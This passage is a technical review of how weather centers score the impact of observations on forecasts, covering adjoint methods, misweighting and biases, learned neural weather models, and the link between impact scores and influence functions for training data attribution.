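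Forecasters at a real center never know the true state of the atmosphere, but their next analysis includes another six hours of observations. Deleting earlier observations that conflict with the next analysis brings some of that later information into the earlier one. In Chen and Kalnay's experiment, most of the improvement came from these corrections accumulating over past cycles, so new forecasts could benefit without waiting for future data.

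Blacklisting an instrument because of one harmful score has no such advantage. The score reflects the random error of a past reading, which does not predict the random error of the next one. Proactive quality control rejects a reading only for the analysis it is correcting, and assesses the same station's next reading afresh.

The size of the scores also mattered more than their sign. Most of the improvement came from deleting the worst 10%, and deleting 50% instead of 30% added little. Chen and Kalnay explain that the worst observations had changed the analysis in ways that grew during the forecast, while the other harmful ones had not.

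Some of the deleted data probably were flawed. In Chen and Kalnay's earlier tests with a 40-variable model, the method helped more when the observations were more flawed, but not when the other faults they tried were larger. The MODIS winds may be an example of flawed data. They recurred in Hotta and colleagues' most successful cases, and a pattern that recurs across cases is much better evidence than a single score. Work with the producers of the winds was also yielding useful information about biases in the differences between observed and forecast values.

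The selection is far from accurate. In Privé and colleagues' artificial world, only about 40% of the observations that seemed to be in the worst tenth at six hours, judged against the system's own analysis, really were, compared with the 10% that random selection would have found. The wrongly selected observations improved short forecasts on average. Privé and colleagues used the adjoint method, so the figure may differ for the ensemble method that Chen and Kalnay used. Chen and Kalnay's experiment also left out satellite radiances, which make up most of the data that operational systems use.

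## When does the method rank observations wrongly?

Wrong assumptions in the assimilation system or a poorly chosen measure of forecast error can make an instrument rank too high or too low, no matter how many scores the center averages.

### Giving an instrument too much weight

The gain, which sets the weight each observation gets, depends on how large the center assumes each instrument's errors to be. The impact calculation uses the same gain to divide credit among the observations, so it doesn't test whether the weights are right.

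The toy atmosphere shows the result when its errors are random. The background and both instruments have independent errors with a true variance of 1. The center checks the forecast against the exact truth. It assumes the correct variance for the background and the second instrument but may underestimate the first instrument's. The table gives averages over many cases.

| Assumed error variance of the first instrument | Its gain | Its share of the impact | Error variance of the analysis | Error variance if the center withholds it |
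|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.67 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | 0.80 | 71% | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The more the center overweights the first instrument, the worse the analysis gets and the larger the instrument's share becomes. In the last row, the center would get a better analysis by leaving the instrument out, yet the instrument gets 71% of the credit. Its readings improve on the background, whose error variance is 1, but the second instrument, used properly, would have improved on it more. The second part of *Observation Impact Metrics In Nwp* warns that the rising share gives the false impression that the new error settings are an improvement.

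ECMWF encountered this problem with the infrared sounder IASI. Lupu and McNally's poster comparing the two methods describes two experiments for June and July 2012 in which IASI was the only source of satellite data. One used ECMWF's operational error settings for IASI, and the other used smaller errors estimated from the data, which gave IASI more weight. Forecasts were better with the operational settings, but the adjoint method rated the smaller errors as better. A related calculation estimated the additional error reduction from using them at 14.8%.

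The smaller errors came from a standard diagnostic that multiplies each innovation by the difference between the observation and the analysis, then averages the products. *Adjoint-based forecast sensitivity applied to observation error variances tuning* (Lupu, Cardinali and McNally, 2015) reports that the estimated standard deviations averaged 40% of the operational ones. Because a reading's weight depends on the inverse of its error variance, each reading would count roughly six times as much. When ECMWF used the estimates for all 191 IASI channels, the background fitted balloon and aircraft temperatures 0.5–2% less well, and forecasts outside the tropics got worse.

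ECMWF had inflated the operational errors on purpose, partly to compensate for a simplification: its system treated the errors of different channels as independent, but some channels, especially those sensitive to humidity, tend to have correlated errors. If ten thermometers shared the same error, they would contain no more information than one, but a system that treated their errors as independent would give them ten times too much weight. Bhatt (2026) describes the same danger for satellite readings taken close together, whose errors can be correlated because of shared local conditions or calibration.

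The adjoint can also help correct the weights. If a center multiplies the assumed error variance of data type i by a factor s, the forecast error changes at the rate

∂e/∂sᵢ = (Hxa − y)ᵢᵀ (∂e/∂y)ᵢ

where y contains the observations and the derivative is taken at s = 1. A positive value means that the center should assume smaller errors for that type, and so give it more weight. With perfect settings, the average would be zero for every type.

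A single case can be misleading. In the original toy atmosphere, the value for the instrument that read −1 is 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, so according to the formula, the less accurate instrument should get more weight. That would have helped here because the background was so far off, but it would be a bad general rule. Even with averages, the method can't distinguish observation errors that are set too high from background errors that are set too low, because doubling all the assumed variances, including the background's, leaves the analysis unchanged.

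The formula also gives only the direction of an adjustment, not its size. Lupu and colleagues therefore used it to choose the 33 IASI channels with the largest values, and took the new error estimates for those channels from the other diagnostic. Most were temperature channels, whose errors have little correlation. This time, forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height improved by about 2% for up to three days in the southern extratropics, and by less in the north. But a center comparing the two settings by the estimated impact of all observations would have seen almost no difference, because that total only rose from 23.06% to 23.12% of the forecast error.

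Healy and colleagues advise using impact scores alongside experiments that add or withhold data. These experiments are essential for checking the system's weights, because a calculation that uses those weights cannot independently confirm them.

### Checking a forecast against its own system's analysis

The impact calculation also needs a stand-in for the truth, and most centers use a later analysis from the same system. That analysis depends on the earlier one through its background, so it can share some of the forecast's errors. Those shared errors cancel when the center subtracts the analysis from the forecast.

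The choice of analysis used to check a forecast can make a large difference to the measured error. Healy and colleagues show that for 12-hour forecasts of tropical humidity at about 1.5 kilometers, the error is around 40% smaller when ECMWF checks an experiment against the experiment's own analysis instead of the operational one. The choice also matters when a center withholds data, as in ECMWF's experiment without conventional observations.

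Shared errors distort impact scores when the weights are wrong, which makes the first problem worse. Todling's *Comparing Two Approaches for Assessing Observation Impact* shows that in an ideal linear system with correct weights, checking forecasts against the analysis gives the right impact on average.

Suppose the later analysis in the random-error example keeps half of the earlier analysis's error. With correct weights, each instrument still gets credit for reducing the squared error by 0.33. But if the center assumes an error variance of 1/8 for the first instrument, the retained error raises that instrument's credit from 0.24 to 0.80 and its share from 71% to 89%. The instrument then gets more than twice the credit it would get with the correct weight, even though the analysis would be better without it. A similar effect may have contributed to the misleading IASI result.

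Privé and colleagues could measure the distortion because their simulated atmosphere had a known true state. They calculated impacts for forecasts of 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours in a simulated July and August, once using the true state and once using the system's own analysis. In the shorter forecasts, using the analysis made the total benefit of the observations look 50–75% larger than it was, and the gap was largest at 12 hours. By 48 hours, the two results were much closer.

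The adjoint estimates were less distorted, by around 20–30%, but unevenly. They favored wind observations and gave too little credit to humidity readings from balloons and one microwave humidity sounder. Privé and colleagues suggest that balloon winds were favored partly because of launch times. Many balloons go up at midnight UTC and few six hours later, so the 6 a.m. analysis has little new balloon data to correct errors left by the midnight readings. The forecast and the analysis therefore agree too well in those places.

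At 12 to 24 hours, the adjoint estimates made with the system's own analysis came very close to the true total. Privé and colleagues call this a "lucky guess", because the adjoint missed part of the benefit, the analysis exaggerated it, and the two errors canceled. The usual closure check can't detect this, since it uses the same analysis to calculate both the estimated and the actual change in forecast error.

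An instrument's readings can also look more helpful than they are if the instrument has the same bias as the analysis. If the weather model has a bias that no observations correct, accurate readings can look less helpful than they are because they pull the forecast away from a biased reference. The simulation included few such biases, and for most data types its impacts were 40–60% smaller than in the real system, so its percentages may not apply to operational forecasts.

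### Using observations as the reference

A center can avoid some of these problems by checking forecasts against later observations. Todling tested this in NASA's system for August 2007 by comparing how well 30-hour and 24-hour forecasts predicted instrument readings at the forecast time. The comparison needs only the differences between forecasts and observations, most of which the system already produces, so it doesn't require an adjoint.

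To isolate the effect of the reference, Todling repeated the calculation, replacing the observations with the analysis converted to the values the instruments would have reported. The daily totals were usually close, which suggests that the weights were reasonable overall. But using the analysis gave a larger benefit for every type of data.

Balloons had a much smaller share of the impact in the observation-based results than in the ordinary adjoint results, while two satellite sounders, AMSU-A and AIRS, had larger shares. This doesn't necessarily mean the adjoint method overrated balloons, because Todling's breakdown shows which later readings the newer forecast predicted better, not which earlier readings improved it. If balloon data over Europe improve a forecast of what a satellite will measure over Russia the next day, the breakdown counts that improvement under the satellite.

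Centers can instead keep the adjoint and change only the error measure, so that credit still goes to the observations that improved the forecast. Cardinali tested an observation-based measure in 2018. According to Healy and colleagues, observation-based results differed from the usual ones partly because observations cover the globe unevenly and satellite data give more weight to the stratosphere, the layer above most weather.

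Observations also have biases, and they aren't fully independent of the model, because many centers use it to help correct satellite readings for bias. Hu and colleagues list comparisons between the two kinds of reference as a topic for further research, so there is no agreed replacement for the analysis. Calculating the scores with each reference would at least show which rankings depend on the choice of reference.

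### Benefits that come through other instruments

Some observations are valuable mainly because they make other observations more useful. Satellite radiances often have substantial biases, which many centers estimate as part of the assimilation. The software adjusts the radiances to remove persistent differences from the model's values, but errors in the model may have caused those differences.

Suppose the true temperature at some height is always −50 degrees, a satellite measures it correctly, and the model drifts to −49. The software treats the one-degree difference as a satellite error and adds a degree to the satellite's readings. The innovations (the differences between the readings and the model's forecast) become zero, but the model is still a degree too warm.

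Anchor observations, such as balloon readings and radio occultation, can prevent this because the software doesn't correct them. An occultation reading of −50 pulls the analysis toward the truth, so the satellite's readings no longer seem so low. The software then reduces its correction, and the satellite's data start to pull the model in the right direction.

An impact score doesn't capture this benefit because it covers only one cycle, while the bias correction can take weeks to adjust. The score credits the satellite for its improved readings and radio occultation only for its direct effect on the analysis.

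This may explain why two measures of radio occultation's value disagreed at the Met Office. When Candy and colleagues withheld radio occultation, forecasts got considerably worse, although it made up only 0.1% of the soundings. Yet its impact score for the same period was weak. They suggested anchoring as a possible cause and planned to study it further. The Met Office has since run several experiments on radio occultation's role as an anchor, and Lewis (2024) reports that impact scores tend to underestimate the value of these data. By then, the number of occultations had grown from about 2,000 a day in 2019 to 12,000 a day.

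Anchoring may not be the only reason. Ingleby points out that radio occultation is most useful for temperatures in the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere. The usual error measure emphasizes lower levels. In a NASA test for December 2011, Todling found that radio occultation had little effect on 24-hour forecasts by the usual measure, but a large effect on how well the analysis fitted the observations. The test changed both the forecast length and the error measure, so it can't separate the possible causes.

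Denial experiments can detect anchoring if the bias correction is free to adjust and the experiment is long enough for the model to drift, but they don't show how the benefit arises. In *The importance of the timing of anchor observations*, Fowler, Lawless and colleagues (2025) instead developed a theory of how anchor observations help, because they considered the available measures of those observations' value unreliable.

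### How far ahead the linear model works

The adjoint's linear approximation works only for small changes over short periods. Over longer periods, actual forecast errors stop growing once the forecast is no better than a random guess, but in a linear model they can grow forever.

The approximation fails sooner for smaller-scale weather. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which it broke down after 54 hours in a global model with 80-kilometer resolution, but after only 1.5 hours in a regional model with 2.2-kilometer resolution. The regional model simulates individual storm clouds, which develop quickly and can appear or vanish after a slight change in temperature or humidity. An adjoint that works for a global forecast a day ahead may therefore be useless for forecasting thunderstorms a few hours ahead. The ensemble method is an alternative because it needs no linearized weather model.

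Measured against the known truth in Privé and colleagues' simulation, the adjoint captured about 90% of the observations' total benefit at 6 hours but only 64% at 48 hours. Their adjoint included a simplified treatment of convection, so leaving out moist processes altogether can't explain the drop.

A shortfall that affected all data equally wouldn't change the rankings, but the impact of each data type also changes differently with forecast length. The table gives examples from the simulation, again using the known truth.

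| Region | Impact grew from 6 to 48 hours | Impact stayed about the same | Impact was largest at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the tropics | AMSU-A, IASI, satellite winds, balloon temperatures | Radio occultation, aircraft temperatures | Balloon humidity |
| Tropics | AMSU-A | | Satellite winds, aircraft winds, balloons, surface observations |

Outside the tropics, many errors grow for days along with large weather systems, so the benefit of correcting them early grows too. In the tropics, convection can quickly erase the information that observations added. Humidity data lose much of their impact over time everywhere, probably because errors in the weather model soon undo the correction. Humidity data therefore rank higher when impact is measured at 6 hours than at 48 hours.

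The rankings of individual observations changed even more. In Privé and colleagues' samples, only 14–27% of the observations with the most extreme effects at 48 hours had been among the most extreme in the same direction at 6 hours.

The linear model works better for shorter forecasts, but errors shared by the forecast and the analysis do more harm at short lengths. Privé and colleagues doubt that any length is best for a center that can check forecasts only against its own analysis. The usual 24 hours is a reasonable compromise, but both kinds of error remain.

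Leaving dates with implausible scores out of the statistics, as ECMWF does, can't correct a linear model that is moderately wrong every day.

### What the error measure leaves out

Even with perfect weights, a known truth and an exact model, the ranking would depend on which forecast errors the center counts. Most centers use a version of the following formula, where each letter in the brackets stands for a forecast error:

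e = ½ Σ w [u² + v² + (cp/Tr)T² + Rd Tr(p/pr)² + ε(L²/(cp Tr))q²]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u, v | Errors in the two components of horizontal wind |
| T, p, q | Errors in temperature, surface pressure and humidity |
| w | Weight for each part of the atmosphere |
| cp, Rd, L | Physical constants: the heat capacity of air, the gas constant for dry air and the latent heat of condensation |
| Tr, pr | Fixed reference temperature and pressure |
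| ε | Weight for humidity |

The constants convert all the errors into energy. With a reference temperature of 280 kelvin, a temperature error of 1 degree counts as much as a wind error of 1.9 meters per second. The humidity weight is a choice. Privé and colleagues set it to 0.3, so an error of 1 gram of water vapor per kilogram of air counted as much as a temperature error of about 1.4 degrees. ECMWF's operational calculation uses a dry measure, which sets the weight to zero.

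In Todling's results for August 2007, the microwave humidity sounder AMSU-B had almost no impact under two dry measures, but a noticeable one under a measure that included humidity. This was partly because the adjoint model left out convection, so it couldn't trace an error in wind or temperature back to the humidity that had helped cause it. Humidity data can still get credit under a dry measure for correcting the winds, as it does at ECMWF.

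How a measure weights different heights also matters. Todling compared two dry measures that differed only in this weighting. One weighted each layer of the atmosphere by its mass, which put about 90% of the weight below the 100-hectopascal pressure level, about 16 kilometers up. The other weighted each layer by the change in the logarithm of pressure across it, which is close to weighting by thickness, and put only about a fifth of the weight below that level.

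Both rankings used the same observations and forecasts. With the first measure, balloons had an impact comparable to AMSU-A and AIRS. With the second, AMSU-A was far ahead, largely because of two channels that measure the stratosphere. Aircraft ranked above HIRS, an older infrared sounder, when the lower atmosphere counted most, and below it with the other measure.

This matters when a center uses the scores to tune its system. Lupu and colleagues chose their IASI channels to reduce a dry energy measure, which gives the stratosphere little weight. Forecasts improved at lower levels, but errors in stratospheric temperature and wind grew by up to 2% in the southern extratropics. The researchers suspected that the assumed background errors at those heights needed attention. The measure's low weighting of the stratosphere may also have contributed.

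Regional forecasts need yet another kind of measure. If a model predicts a thunderstorm 20 kilometers from where it occurs, a point-by-point comparison penalizes the forecast twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting rain in the wrong place. A forecast with no storm would get only the first penalty. Hu and colleagues recommend measures that distinguish errors in a storm's position from errors in its intensity and shape.

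Todling concludes that rankings of observing systems are rather subjective, and argues that centers should improve their assimilation mainly by studying how observations differ from the background and the analysis. Those differences relate directly to the assimilation step and don't depend on a 24-hour forecast. But they can't show whether a correction will grow and improve the forecast or fade within hours, which is why centers developed impact scores.

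## What changes when the weather model is itself a neural network?

Since February 25, 2025, ECMWF has run two forecasting models side by side. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) computes the weather from the laws of physics. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network trained on records of past weather. Each AIFS forecast starts from an analysis that the IFS produced, because AIFS does no data assimilation.

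A learned forecast depends on the observations used to estimate today's starting state, x, and on the historical record used to train the network's weights, θ. Observation impact concerns the data's effect through x, while training data attribution concerns its effect through θ. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather made by running one assimilation system over decades of old observations).

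A balloon reading from this morning changes the initial state x and affects the next few forecasts. A reading from 1995 can affect the network's weights θ through the reanalysis, and so slightly influence every forecast the network makes. To measure the effect of this morning's reading, a center can repeat the assimilation without it and run the network again, which takes minutes. To measure the effect of the 1995 reading, it would have to redo part of the reanalysis and retrain the network.

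### Withholding today's observations

ECMWF has run denial experiments with both the IFS and the AIFS. For June–August 2022 and December 2022–February 2023, it produced one set of analyses with the full observing system and four more that each left out one type of observation: conventional observations, microwave radiances, infrared radiances or radio occultation. Both models then made ten-day forecasts from the same analyses, so any difference in how much skill they lose comes from the forecast models.

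The observation types ranked similarly by impact. In both models, withholding conventional observations did the most harm in the northern extratropics, and withholding microwave radiances did the most harm in the southern extratropics. But AIFS's errors usually grew by a larger percentage than the IFS's. In the tropics, the increase was up to about twice as large, whether the withheld data were conventional, microwave or infrared.

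AIFS was still more accurate. With all the data, its errors in the middle and upper troposphere were mostly 10–25% smaller. At day five, this advantage extended the forecast range by about half a day in the northern extratropics, a day in the southern extratropics and a day and a half in the tropics. Outside the tropics, removing data shortened AIFS's range by only about six hours at worst.

Radio occultation was an exception. Withholding it affected both models similarly in the troposphere, but in the tropical stratosphere it had a large effect on the IFS and a much weaker one on AIFS. This version of AIFS has only one level above 100 hectopascals, and its training gave less weight to errors at greater heights. Weighting heights differently can change an impact ranking after the fact, but here the weighting used in training probably also limited what the network learned to do with the data.

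### Missing information or unfamiliar input?

ECMWF suggests two reasons for the larger losses in AIFS. One is that AIFS adds less error of its own during the forecast, so errors in the starting state make up more of the total. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the two sources of error are independent, so that their squares add up, and the missing data add the same amount to both models' squared error. If the error of AIFS is 25% smaller with no data missing, its squared error is 44% smaller, and the same addition is a percentage increase about 1.8 times as large. If the error is only 10% smaller, the factor is 1.2. Smaller model error could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not a full doubling.

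The other reason is that analyses made without some of the data differ from those AIFS was trained on. ECMWF had already run into this problem while testing a new version of the IFS, cycle 50r1. Its analyses were more accurate than the old version's, but AIFS forecasts that started from them were significantly worse. The forecasts recovered only after ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS on the new analyses, adjusting its weights with further training.

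Withholding data also changes the analyses themselves. Without conventional observations, average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hectopascals at high latitudes, and parts of the lower tropical troposphere became more than 0.4 degrees cooler on average. Withholding any other data type typically changed average tropospheric temperatures by less than 0.2 degrees. Withholding conventional observations also worsened AIFS forecasts relative to IFS forecasts more consistently than withholding any other data type, which fits this explanation.

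The seasonal differences fit the first explanation better. The analyses changed in both periods, but AIFS lost more accuracy in June–August, when its advantage over the IFS was also about twice as large. ECMWF thinks both causes contribute and that unfamiliar input may matter more where the analyses changed most. Fine-tuning AIFS on the reduced analyses would help separate the two causes, because any accuracy it regained could not have depended on the missing observations. ECMWF has proposed this test but not yet run it.

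The effect can be far larger in a model that has no physics-based analysis to start from. ECMWF is developing such a model, AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), which learns from observations alone and forecasts directly from them. When ECMWF withheld some observations from the input of a very early version, the losses were up to a hundred times as large as in the IFS. Training the model with some observations missing, or fine-tuning it for the reduced input, might make it more robust.

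### An adjoint without the programming

Forecasting centers spent years writing adjoints for their physics-based models. A neural network gets one almost for free, because the software that trains it already differentiates every operation automatically. Training uses this automatic differentiation to find how the error changes with the weights, ∂e/∂θ. If one instead holds the weights fixed and continues the backward pass to the input, the result is ∂e/∂x, the gradient that an adjoint model computes. For a forecast of n steps,

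∂e/∂x₀ = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ ∂e/∂xₙ

where x₀ is the starting state, xₙ is the forecast, and each J contains the derivatives of one step's output with respect to its input.

Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, used this to calculate observation impacts for GraphDOP, an AI-DOP model. They adapted Langland and Baker's two-forecast formula. Because GraphDOP takes observations as its input, the formula no longer needs the gain:

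impact of observation i = δyᵢ [MbᵀC(xfb − xt) + MaᵀC(xfa − xt)]ᵢ

The innovation δyᵢ is the observation minus GraphDOP's 12-hour forecast of it. One forecast (xfa) starts from the real observations and the other (xfb) from the predicted ones. Automatic differentiation computes both adjoints.

The researchers trained a small version of GraphDOP on 2013–2021 data from selected instruments, then scored its 12-hour forecasts for January and February 2023. Most types of data reduced the forecast error. As in 4D-Var, observations near the end of the input window helped most, and surface pressure readings from remote places had more impact than those from Europe or the United States.

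Two channels of ATMS, a microwave sounder, made forecasts worse on average. Both respond to a mixture of the surface and the atmosphere, which may be hard for the network to separate. The scores also depended on GraphDOP's forecast errors. Its forecasts were slightly too cold over northern Canada, so readings there that were warmer than the forecast tended to be scored as helpful and colder ones as harmful, whether or not the thermometers were accurate.

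In another test, the researchers calculated how GraphDOP's 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended on a microwave channel at different stages of training. The sensitivities were weak after 1,500 training steps, but after 50,000 they formed a clear pattern, strongest to the west of the island, where its weather usually comes from.

Laloyaux and colleagues suggest that impact scores could help in choosing better training data. However, the scores measure what happens when a trained network receives certain readings as input, not what it would have learned without them. A channel that makes forecasts worse as input might still have taught the network something useful about other data. The researchers mention withholding harmful data from the input or from the training set as future work, but only withholding it from the training set would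 test whether the scores help in choosing training data.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong gradients

Automatic differentiation gives the exact gradient of the network, but the network may respond to changes differently from the atmosphere. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) tested the learned model GraphCast. Its adjoint passed the standard check for coding errors to 15 digits. But when the researchers altered the wind at one point in the jet stream, a strong response remained at that point six hours later. In MPAS-A, a physics-based model, the disturbance had moved away by then.

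GraphCast's temperature forecast also lacked the expected sensitivity to upstream temperatures, and it was about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A's. The humidity result is harder to interpret because the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection and other moist processes. The comparison covered only a few examples.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, avoided the problem of an incomplete reference by using a simple system, a simulated fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on the same 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. Even after 100 steps, every network's average forecast error stayed below about 12%. They also compared each network's gradients with those from the simulation's adjoint.

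| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average gradient error | Average similarity of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | Nearly 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | Nearly 2 | 0.3 |

The gradient error is the size of the difference between a network's gradient and the true gradient, divided by the size of the true gradient. Three of the four networks did worse than a network whose gradient was zero everywhere, which would score 1. A similarity of 1 means the patterns match perfectly. The network with the second-best forecasts did no better on either measure than the one with the worst forecasts. Chen and colleagues point out that training penalizes wrong forecasts and constrains the gradients only indirectly.

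Forecast accuracy can be a misleading guide to where a network's gradients are right. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to imitate a chaotic system of three variables with known equations. Its gradients tended to be least realistic in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly in those regions, so a network can forecast well there even if its gradients are wrong.

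Comparisons on real weather have been more encouraging. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) reports correlations of at least 0.7 between the sensitivities of learned and physics-based models in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) reports that both kinds of model traced cyclone Xynthia's strengthening to the same narrow band of moist air. But correlation ignores overall size, so it would not reveal a sensitivity that was ten times too strong. Doyle and Lloveras also consider GraphCast's gradients valid for ten days or more, but there is no conventional adjoint to check them against at that range.

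How much unrealistic gradients matter depends on their use. When Chen and colleagues changed the starting states slightly and reran their networks, the forecasts responded much as the networks' own gradients predicted. The gradients therefore described the networks accurately, even though they were wrong about the fluid. They are good enough for estimating how observations affected a learned model's forecast, but not for assimilation or for deciding where an aircraft should take extra measurements, because both depend on how the real atmosphere responds.

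### Blaming the starting state or the weights

Gradients can also make an error in the model look like an error in the starting state. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) describe using GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting states of 732 forecasts so that the forecasts matched the reanalysis more closely. The average error over ten days fell by 86%. When they gave the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the average improvement was never more than 21%. Many of the adjustments apparently compensated for faults in GraphCast.

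Vonich and Hakim then kept the starting states fixed and made small corrections to GraphCast's weights, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. A better fit therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the starting state or from what the model had learned. To separate the two sources of error, they adjusted the starting states and weights together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This reduced the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast's forecasts still improved about as much as before.

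### Changing the training record

Few studies have tested how a weather model depends on its training data, and the clearest ones add or remove whole years of data. *GraphCast* (2022) describes four versions of the model, trained on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020. The versions trained on more recent data generally forecast the weather of 2021 more accurately. The developers didn't fully understand why, but suspected that the network was learning recent statistical biases in the weather.

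*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) tested a system that steers the IFS toward AIFS forecasts. Fine-tuning AIFS on analyses from 2016–2023 instead of 2016–2020 improved the system's forecasts by up to 10%, with the largest gains in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. In both studies, the longer record was also the more recent one, so it is unclear whether the gains came from having more data or newer data. Training on an older and a newer period of equal length would separate the two effects.

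Researchers can also look for signs of memorization without retraining a model, by checking whether it does better on the years it trained on. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in performance between training years and later years for GraphCast or FCN3, another learned model. This is weak evidence about the value of any particular data, because a model can depend heavily on its training record without memorizing it.

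No published study seems to trace a learned weather forecast back to particular days or instruments in the training record. Weather models would be a practical place to try this. Laloyaux and colleagues trained their small GraphDOP on only four graphics processors, so researchers could retrain a model of that size many times, leaving out chosen data each time. They could then use later observations to measure how much worse each version had become.

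## Is training data attribution the same calculation?

The influence function, the best-known method of training data attribution, multiplies the same three quantities as an observation's impact score: the gradient of the result, an inverse curvature matrix and the gradient of one data point's misfit. But the influence function uses the data point's gradient at the end of the fit, while the impact score uses it at the start, so the two measure different things. Several assumptions that hold reasonably well in data assimilation also fail for large models.

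### Deriving the influence function

Hampel introduced influence functions in statistics in the 1970s. Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The derivation uses only the fact that a gradient is zero at a minimum.

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimize the total loss L(θ), which is the sum of the losses Lᵢ(θ) on the individual examples. Now count example i slightly less, by a fraction ε, so that training minimizes L − εLᵢ instead. The minimum moves by some amount Δθ, and the gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

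∇L(θ + Δθ) − ε∇Lᵢ(θ + Δθ) = 0

Close to the old minimum, ∇L(θ + Δθ) is approximately AΔθ, where A is the curvature matrix of the total loss, and ∇Lᵢ has hardly changed. Solving for the shift gives

Δθ ≈ ε A⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

The weights move furthest in directions of low curvature, where the rest of the data constrain them least. To find what the shift does to a behavior φ, multiply it by the behavior's gradient:

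change in φ ≈ ε ∇φ(θ)ᵀ A⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Setting ε to 1 estimates the effect of removing the example completely, without retraining anything.

The behavior can be any single number that varies smoothly with the weights. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's total loss over a test set. An auditor could likewise combine the results from a thousand test prompts into one score and trace it once, much as forecasters trace one error measure for the whole globe.

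Some behaviors, such as how manipulative an answer sounds, have no obvious formula. In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a method for handling such behaviors. The auditor has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses a second language model to grade them. A formula from reinforcement learning then turns the grades into a gradient that favors the highly graded answers.

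### Matching the terms

In data assimilation, the cost also adds up the misfits of individual data points. If the observation operators are linear and the observations' errors are independent, the misfit of observation i is

ℓᵢ(x) = (yᵢ − hᵢx)² / (2rᵢ)

where yᵢ is the reading, hᵢx is the model's value for it and rᵢ is the assumed error variance. At the background, the difference in the brackets is the innovation δyᵢ, so the gradient there is −hᵢᵀδyᵢ/rᵢ. Multiplying this by −A⁻¹, where A is now the curvature of the assimilation cost, gives exactly the part of the correction that comes from observation i. Its impact is therefore

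impact of observation i = −∇ℓᵢ(xb)ᵀ A⁻¹ g

where xb is the background and g is the average of the forecast-error gradients at the background and the analysis. The minus sign is there because the score measures the effect of having the observation. The influence formula above measures the effect of losing the example.

| Ingredient | Observation impact | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Data point | Observation | Training example |
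| What the fit adjusts | Starting state of the forecast | Weights of the AI model |
| Misfit of one data point | Squared difference from the reading, scaled by its error variance | Loss on the example |
| Curvature matrix | Of the assimilation cost | Of the total training loss |
| Result to explain | Forecast error | Chosen behavior |
| Point at which the data gradient applies | Background | Trained weights |
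| Point at which the result's gradient applies | Average of background and analysis | Trained weights |

Both fields use the implicit function theorem, which describes how a minimum moves when the data change. Cioaca, Sandu and de Sturler (2013) use it in *Efficient methods for computing observation impact in 4D-Var data assimilation* to derive the sensitivity of a forecast to its observations. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) use it in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* to derive influence functions.

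### Before the fit or after it

Impact scores add up to the total improvement because the calculation starts from the background, where the background term of the cost has zero gradient and only the observations contribute gradients. When the cost is quadratic, multiplying the sum of those gradients by −A⁻¹ gives the correction that takes the background to the analysis. Each observation supplies one term of the sum, and therefore one part of the correction. The averaged gradient g then converts the correction into the exact change in squared error.

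At the fitted solution, the gradients cancel instead. In the toy atmosphere, the analysis is 0.5. The first instrument also read 0.5, so its misfit has a gradient of zero there. The second read −1, which gives a gradient of 1.5, and the background of 2 gives −1.5. The squared error has a slope of 1 at the analysis, and the inverse curvature is 1/3. The influence function therefore predicts these effects of removal on the squared error:

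- first instrument: 1 × 1/3 × 0 = 0
- second instrument: 1 × 1/3 × 1.5 = +0.5

The true effects are 0 and +1.31. The influence function correctly predicts no change from removing the first instrument, but gives less than half the true loss for the second.

The prediction for the second instrument is too small for two reasons. Removing the instrument lowers the curvature from 3 to 2, so the estimate moves by 0.75 instead of 0.5. The slope of the squared error also rises from 1 to 2.5 over that move, averaging 1.75, so the squared error increases by 0.75 × 1.75, or 1.31. The influence function keeps both the curvature and slope fixed, which is accurate only for small changes. If the center gave the second instrument 1% less weight, the predicted increase of 0.005 would be correct to within 1%.

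One passage among billions hardly changes the curvature of a language model's loss, so this error should matter less for single examples than for whole sources. A large web crawl, like the second instrument here, may supply much of the curvature in some directions.

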